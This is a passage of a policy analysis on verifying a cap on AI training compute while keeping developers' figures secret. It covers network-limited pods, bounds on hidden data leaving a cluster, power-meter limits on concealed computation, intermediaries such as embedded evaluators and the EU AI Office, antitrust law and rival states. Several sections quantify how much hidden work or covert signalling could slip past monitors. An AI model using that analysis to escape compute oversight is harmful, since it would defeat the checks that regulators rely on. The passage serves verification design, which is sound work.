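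At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, one pod would take 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a forbidden run would need many pods. A correction to all 500 billion parameters of Cedar's model, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If a pod's connection allows 100,000 tokens a second, also at two bytes each, sending one full correction would take 58 days. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange corrections after every step, perhaps 100,000 times in all.

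That calculation is too favourable to the verifier, because researchers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, describes a pod-based design meant only to make secret training so inefficient that nobody could afford to train a model ten or more times the size of today's largest. A ceiling close to the size of current models would need tighter limits.

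Inspectors would check the wiring and the devices that limit the traffic, without seeing any code or data. They would also see how many pods there were, and could estimate from this how much of its computing a developer used to serve customers. The actual amount of traffic would reveal more about the developer's business, but a device can enforce a maximum without reporting how much traffic passes through it.

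Pods are also among the quicker options to put in place. Scher and Thiergart thought pods would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the data centre. The main gap is that a pod allowed to answer questions can also write text for training another model, or work through practice problems for reinforcement learning. If the ceiling counts that work as training, as the European Commission's method counts synthetic data, slow connections will not keep the total below the limit.

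### Checking what leaves a cluster

Two proposals from 2026 would let a data centre keep running models for customers while making it hard to conceal training there.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a network interlock. All traffic to and from a group of chips passes through the verifier's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. From time to time the verifier picks an output, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well, because a better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

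A token with 65,536 possible values can carry 16 bits of hidden information, but only one bit if repeating the permitted computation narrows it to two equally likely values. In the pod example, sending a terabyte of corrections inside the answers would then take two and a half years instead of 58 days.

The proposal gives three ways to repeat the computation without exposing the data. The developer could do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside one the developer controls, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof. In each case the verifier should learn only how well the output matches and, unless the developer pads it, the amount of encrypted traffic. The proposal outlines a prototype but does not report building one.

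*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes that a data centre show it is not training a frontier model by proving that its work divides into small independent parts. When a model is in use, each answer depends only on the fixed model and one user's text, so it can be reproduced separately. Training does not divide this way, because each step begins with the weights that the earlier steps produced. The proposal argues that the test works even against training methods designed to defeat it, and that the developer can still run models and keep its data confidential.

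The proof would show a verifier that a site was not doing frontier training, without revealing how much compute the site used. Under a ceiling, that would suit every site except those where developers train permitted models. The results would also reveal which sites those were, so a rival that learned the results could tell where to look for the next model. The argument is theoretical, and the protocols are new.

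*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an overview of methods that check inference, gives an idea of how strict such checks would have to be. To be confident that they would substantially slow training with today's algorithms, its author wants at least one of three things:

- proof that known work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory;
- a wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes;
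- repeated computations that leave less than 0.01 per cent of the output's capacity for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. In the token example, one hidden bit in 16 leaves about 6 per cent, 600 times the limit.

### What a power meter can show

Every operation uses energy, so electricity meter readings set an upper limit on how much a cluster can have computed. The meter is separate from the chips, and inspectors could add it to an existing data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work a developer could hide from such a meter.

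The amount of computation inferred from a power reading depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varies even on the same chip. On an Nvidia A100, operations in the common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A verifier that cannot tell which figure applies has to accept a reading that fits the higher one, even if the declared work used only half as much energy. The difference could have powered hidden operations, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it is not computing, about 41 watts, would allow more work to be hidden.

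Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of capacity, which is the chip's published top speed in the declared number format multiplied by the time. If the declared work takes up a share h of capacity, the energy reading limits hidden work to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

where 0.26 comes from the 41 watts. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This limits it to 2 × (1 − h), because the chip's fastest format runs at twice the speed of the declared one. The two limits meet when h is 0.42, and both are then 1.16. In the worst case, therefore, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. That worst case is close to the 40 per cent utilisation in the cluster example.

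The figure of 1.16 is a calculated maximum that real chips may not reach. In a test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues got hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity past the meter. For that chip, the true limit with a meter that also confirms the declared format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further checks lower the maximum. The last column of the table below applies each share to 100,000 chips running for 90 days. The shares are fractions of top speed, so the column multiplies them by the 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP the cluster could perform at that speed, rather than the 3.1 × 10²⁶ it performs in practice.

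| What the verifier has | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A meter and confirmation of the declared number format | At most 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, as shown in the test | At least 0.41 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Also a re-run of the declared work at a known clock speed | At most 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Also good reason to think that hidden work needs as much energy as a measured piece of a language model | At most 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
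| Also knowledge that the chips were busy throughout | At most 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

The meter with a format check is not enough to verify a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the amount of work hidden in the test, when scaled up, would be three times the ceiling. Kimpson and colleagues think a frontier training run would need a 16-bit format. If the hidden work uses one, the calculated maximum falls to 0.66, which is still about five times the ceiling.

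With all the checks, the maximum is 4.6 × 10²⁵, less than half the ceiling, so the verifier could rule out a separate forbidden run within one quarter. It could not rule out a run lasting three quarters, which could reach about 1.4 × 10²⁶. It also could not rule out that the developer had added that maximum to a declared run as large as Dogwood's, which would give about the same total.

Nobody can achieve the lowest figure yet, because the verifier would need to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the declared work still leaves a maximum of about 1, barely better than the meter and format check. The lowest figures also assume that hidden work resembles one of two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured.

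The scaling to 100,000 chips is only an illustration. Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip model, using its internal energy counter instead of an outside meter. They do not extend their bound to a whole data centre, where a developer could spread declared work unevenly across many chips. An outside meter would also measure energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would add to the uncertainty.

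### Tighter bounds and more exposure

A meter that reports only total energy reveals little on its own, and this bound needs only the total. A record of power from moment to moment would reveal more, such as when a run started and stopped. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's structure from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic field. An agreement could therefore require the meter to add up the energy and discard the detailed record.

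The stricter bounds are harder to check without exposing the developer's secrets, because someone has to rerun the declared work with the same weights and data to find out how much energy it should have taken. A rival government that did this on its own computers would see much more than the developer's training compute. The isolated computers in Cankaya's design could rerun the work instead and release only the energy figure, or just a pass result. A verifier that wants a tight bound from power measurements therefore also needs most of the equipment for re-execution, and the meter serves as a cross-check for work that the taps may have missed.

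### Permitting only hardware that cannot break the rule

Most of the accounting is unnecessary for chips that cannot take part in a large training run, because nobody has to know what they do. Scher and Thiergart would exempt such hardware from monitoring, and the exemption could cover small sites, ordinary processors and chips designed only to run finished models. They warn that a site's size is an unreliable guide, since several sites with 5,000 chips each could train a model together. Pods deal with this by restricting the connections between groups of chips.

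Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips puts 68,000 of them into pods. In 90 days the remaining 32,000 can perform just under 10²⁶ FLOP at their usual speed, so they cannot exceed the ceiling in that time whatever program they run. A verifier that assumed top speed would allow only about 12,900 chips outside the pods. Either way, the verifier would check wiring and count chips instead of examining weights, training data or code.

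Such an arrangement could also hide fairly well which developer is ahead. Suppose each developer were allowed one training hall with at most 32,000 chips. If an inspector reported only that the hall was within this limit, the report would not reveal whether the developer had filled it, how often it trained models or how large they were. The number of pods would still reveal something about the developer's business, unless inspectors checked the pods without publishing a count.

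A data hall must not carry a training run over from one quarter to the next. One way to prevent this is to wipe its memory at the end of each quarter. Cankaya suggests filling the memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then testing that all the data is there. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for its disks. Before the wipe, a developer could send its finished model out through a monitored cable, and any later training of that model would count towards the same total as its earlier training.

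Developers would lose flexibility in exchange for this privacy. A company that normally trains at night and serves customers by day could no longer switch chips between the two tasks, and its training hall might sit idle during a sudden rise in customer demand. This may be acceptable to a developer near the ceiling, since it cannot use all its chips for one run anyway. It would be a heavier burden on a developer that runs many medium-sized experiments, all of which the agreement permits.

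### What is ready

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use equipment: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others use people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider the second group closest to ready because it needs no new technology. How well it works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

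They think developers will probably be able to get round the equipment until there is substantial progress. For taps, suitable devices still have to be designed, along with a way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. The sensor approach still lacks, among other things, tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and tests for programs designed to fool a partial re-run. They recommend funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the systems.

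In 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how soon each verification method could be ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods, apart from the secure processor beside the chip, would first need years of research. They thought more physical access could often make up for missing technology, so an agreement could start before all of it was ready.

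Cankaya's more recent overview has a shorter timetable. It requires a system that governments could install within weeks or months, so it relies on parts that manufacturers already make. A treaty would probably need a fixed, tamper-resistant version of the device that removes hidden signals, and he says nobody has built one yet. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at the connection speeds used inside AI clusters. The software that reproduces a chip's exact rounding is a proof of concept that he has not tried to make fast.

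If governments wanted to enforce a ceiling soon, they would therefore have to begin with chip counts, cameras and interviews. These methods also give an inspector the most direct evidence of how many chips a developer has and what its staff are working on.

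## Intermediaries who see the figures and publish only the result

When inspectors count chips and interview staff, secrecy depends on whom they tell. In the simplest arrangement, one trusted body inspects every developer and publishes only whether each has passed. That body could be a cloud company, a group of evaluators working inside AI companies, or a public authority. By December 2026, one group of evaluators had seen confidential information from four rival developers, though not to check a ceiling.

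### One body that sees everything

At the end of each quarter, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would send the body their training compute totals and the supporting records. Its inspectors would compare these with chip counts and question the developers' staff. Four weeks later, the body would announce all four results together.

This approach needs no new cryptography, and human inspectors, unlike a sealed device, can follow up anything odd. But the body would know the full ranking and the size of every gap, and anyone who broke into its computers would get four developers' secrets at once. To limit the damage, the body could delete the records after each check and keep only their cryptographic fingerprint, in case someone later disputed a result.

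Inspectors could also take what they know to a new employer. AI companies already fear this from outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A waiting period before an inspector may join a developer would also help. Rankings change so often that an inspector's knowledge of the order might be out of date after six months, but knowledge of a developer's methods would stay useful for longer.

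Existing rules on evaluators' independence have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers. The standard also requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. A competitor that controlled the intermediary would know how every developer ranks.

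The body might also come to favour the developers it inspects and pass one that should fail. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 post by Bak-Coleman, argues that many evaluators have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and people who move between organisations. Such ties matter more when the public sees only the result, though they do not show that anyone has falsified a finding. A levy on all developers could pay for the inspections, and a regulator could assign inspectors to developers.

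Finally, the body must have its office in some country, and that country's government could demand the figures by law or steal them. It would then know how its own developers compared with foreign ones.

### Dividing the figures

One remedy is to prevent any single body from knowing the totals. For example, one body could check the chips and another the length of the run. In Dogwood's case, the first would count 50,000 chips, which together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in practice. The second would find that the run lasted 4.9 million seconds, or about 57 days. Neither could work out the total of 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP alone, but they could use secure multiparty computation to test it against the ceiling without showing each other their figures.

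A thief or a government would then need access to both bodies, so the two should be in different countries. The first body would still know Dogwood's chip total, which would be useful to a rival even on its own. Errors would also be harder to spot, because an inspector who sees only the chips cannot tell if the run's dates make no sense.

A simpler division gives each developer its own inspector, so nobody learns how the developers rank. But an inspector who sees only one developer has less to compare it with, and a lax inspector would be harder to catch.

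### Cloud providers that report on their customers

Many developers rent their computing from cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed making these providers intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks keep records and identify customers to prevent money laundering. A provider's billing records already show how much computing each customer has used, and Heim and colleagues think basic technical data would probably also let the provider distinguish large-scale training from other work without reading the customer's code or data.

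Under a ceiling, the provider would report each customer's training total to an authority, which would publish a pass or a fail. The authority would learn how the developers rank. The scheme's main attraction is that the provider would learn little new.

But the provider may be a rival of its customer. Google, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic and develops its own Gemini models. A duty to classify customers' work would give Google a reason to look at Anthropic's training more closely than billing requires. Google could assign the task to staff who have no contact with its model developers, but Anthropic would have to trust Google to keep the two groups apart.

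Google would also have to report its own training runs. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to companies that supply their own computing, so that none could avoid them by claiming it isn't a customer. But these companies would then be reporting on themselves, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable. The authority would have to add up the reports from all providers, in case a developer had split a run between them.

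The idea has lost support in the United States since 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule for cloud providers. The providers still keep billing records, so a government that wanted such reports could start with those.

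### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors American regulators station in large banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

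Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. Anthropic shows evaluators material it can't make public, and they report their conclusions. A compute ceiling would call for an intermediary for a similar reason.

METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. An evaluator checking a ceiling under these terms might not learn the number of parameters, which it would need to compare the compute total calculated from the chips with one calculated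 from the model.

OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code and training data. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and a compute ceiling would be such a commitment.

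The terms would also make it hard to discover an undeclared run. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee who wanted to report a secret training run would therefore risk exposure. Even then, Apollo could not publish what the employee said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

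Capture is again a concern in choosing an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Six companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators in the White House accord of September 2026, but National Law Review notes that this accord is voluntary. The accord does not specify who counts as independent or require anyone to publish the results.

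### What METR's reports have already revealed

METR has come closest to acting as one trusted body for the whole industry. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential evidence (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR wrote a private report for each company and a joint one for the public. The companies could approve which confidential evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. The pilot did not assess training compute, only the risk that AI agents would act against their developers, but it shows that four rivals were willing to share secrets with the same organisation.

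A later METR report had more to do with which developer is ahead. On 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up, partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

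Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but not how. But the redactions also hid some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A report on a ceiling would need fewer public details than a report on speed, since the reader only has to know whether the developer complied. However, the agreement would have to exempt the result from redaction, or a developer could suppress a failing result.

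### The European AI Office

A public authority has powers that a private evaluator lacks. The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the right to request technical documentation that includes the number of operations used in training and how long the training took.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete them once they no longer need them. But the Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

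The list works like the bands in the example of the four developers. All four models are above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and would probably appear on it, without their totals and in no particular order. The list is a less exact guide to compute than the bands, because the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable, and can leave out a model above the threshold if it accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

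The timing of additions to the list could also reveal information. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, even if the model hasn't crossed it yet. If the Commission added each model as soon as it received the notice, rivals might learn of a large run while it was still under way. Updating the list on fixed dates would hide when each notice arrived.

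The duties on these models began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could fine their providers from August 2026. The Office therefore already has a legal way to get most of the figures it would need to enforce a ceiling. But the figures come from the developers, so the Office would still have to check them and look for unreported runs.

American law is moving towards private auditors. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public will not see the evidence that the auditor examines. The law does not, however, limit training compute.

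### Why competition law favours secrecy

Developers also have a legal reason not to show each other their plans or capacity figures. If Birch knows that Cedar will not train a new model until next summer, it can safely delay its own to save money. Customers then get worse products, even though the two companies never agreed to anything. Crowell & Moring (2025), an American law firm, warns that sharing competitively sensitive information may violate antitrust law by itself and may serve as evidence of a conspiracy.

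Using an intermediary lowers this risk but does not remove it. Until 2023, American guidelines described a "safety zone" for exchanges of information that met certain conditions. Suppose that an intermediary told the four developers their combined quarterly total of 2.68 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even this would have met only two of the five conditions:

| Condition in the withdrawn guidelines | The four developers |
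|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Met |
| The information is aggregated | Met |
| It is more than three months old | Not met, because the newest figures are four weeks old |
| At least five participants report data | Not met, because there are four |
| Nobody supplies more than 25 per cent of the data | Not met, because Dogwood supplies 37 per cent and Cedar 34 |

The Justice Department has since taken a stricter view. It argues that exchanging information through a third party can break the law even if the information is aggregated, anonymous or old, according to LexBlog. It has set out its concerns in cases including one about pork processors that allegedly colluded by sharing information through a company called Agri Stats (Morrison Foerster's *Information Sharing, Pricing Algorithms, and Antitrust Liability*). A bare pass gives rivals far less information than an industry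 report does, so it is the safest thing for an intermediary to publish.

The ceiling itself raises a larger legal problem. In a "pacing agreement", rival developers would promise to slow down until safety research catches up. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in a 2026 analysis that a court could treat such a promise as an agreement to restrict output. If the court found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement would be illegal regardless of its effects, and a safety justification would probably not change that. If the limit was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

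Holland & Knight cites a 1978 case that suggests a safety argument might fail. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence.

An intermediary can therefore stop Birch from learning Cedar's plans, but it cannot legalize an agreement between them not to train larger models. Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Existing law only partly protects joint research, so Holland & Knight considers government involvement, and perhaps new legislation, important. A ceiling imposed by Congress would largely avoid the problem, because the developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

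### When the rival is another state

These arrangements depend on an intermediary that every government involved trusts. China would have little reason to believe an American non-profit that said American developers had complied, and the US government would not send those developers' figures to an office in Beijing. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei considers coordination with non-democratic governments the hardest of his three steps.

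An international agency is the obvious alternative, but a state may use its inspectors as cover for spying. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites for governments that distrust each other, and its standard agreement obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. In 1999, however, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An agency that knew how every AI developer ranked would be an even more attractive target.

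States could have the agency publish only a single result for each country, since Beijing does not need to know which American developer is ahead, or even each developer's result. The inspectors would still see the same figures. Each government could instead inspect its own developers and vouch for them. This would reveal nothing abroad, but the government would be tempted to pass a developer it wanted to win.

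The cost and delay of methods in which nobody sees the figures are easier to justify between rival states than between companies. A company whose secrets leak can sue the intermediary, and a regulator can punish the employee responsible. But a government that learns a rival's standing may use that knowledge for years, and no court can stop it.

### The case for publishing the figures

Advocates of disclosure think too much is already secret. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. They want policy that lets outsiders verify companies' claims through public information, independent evaluation and whistleblower protections.

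Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge companies to publish more about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their own research. Outside experts could then model where the technology is going, and governments could respond sooner. They point out that OpenAI published the design, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. They argue that rivals would gain little, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures. They would not make such disclosure a legal requirement, and they accept that some information should be shared only with the government.

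Their argument is weaker for exact training totals, which rivals mostly do not know, but stronger as a way of keeping the intermediary honest. If the intermediary publishes only that a developer passed, outsiders cannot tell whether it inspected the developer carefully or simply approved it. Published totals would let researchers compare a developer's claim with its electricity use, its chip purchases and the performance of its models. The totals would also show whether a government was enforcing the ceiling against foreign developers but not its own.

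Some of this checking is possible without revealing current standings. A second body could re-inspect a random sample of cases, or a government could plant false records to see whether the inspectors caught them. Each developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its total every quarter and reveal the number two years later, so that anyone could check the old results. The delay would work best for developers that were well below the ceiling and whose totals had changed since. A developer that had reached the ceiling two years earlier would probably still be there, so its old total would reveal its current one.
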